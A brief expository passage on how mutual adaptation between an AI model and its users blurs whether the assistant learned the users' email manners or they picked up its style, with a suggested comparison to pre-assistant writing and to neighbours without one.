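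Adaptation also makes it harder to tell what an AI has learned. If an assistant and its users agree a little more each year on what makes an email polite, the assistant may have learned their manners, or they may have picked up its own. To find out which, researchers could look at how the same people wrote before they had the assistant and at how their neighbours without one write now, if enough such neighbours remain.
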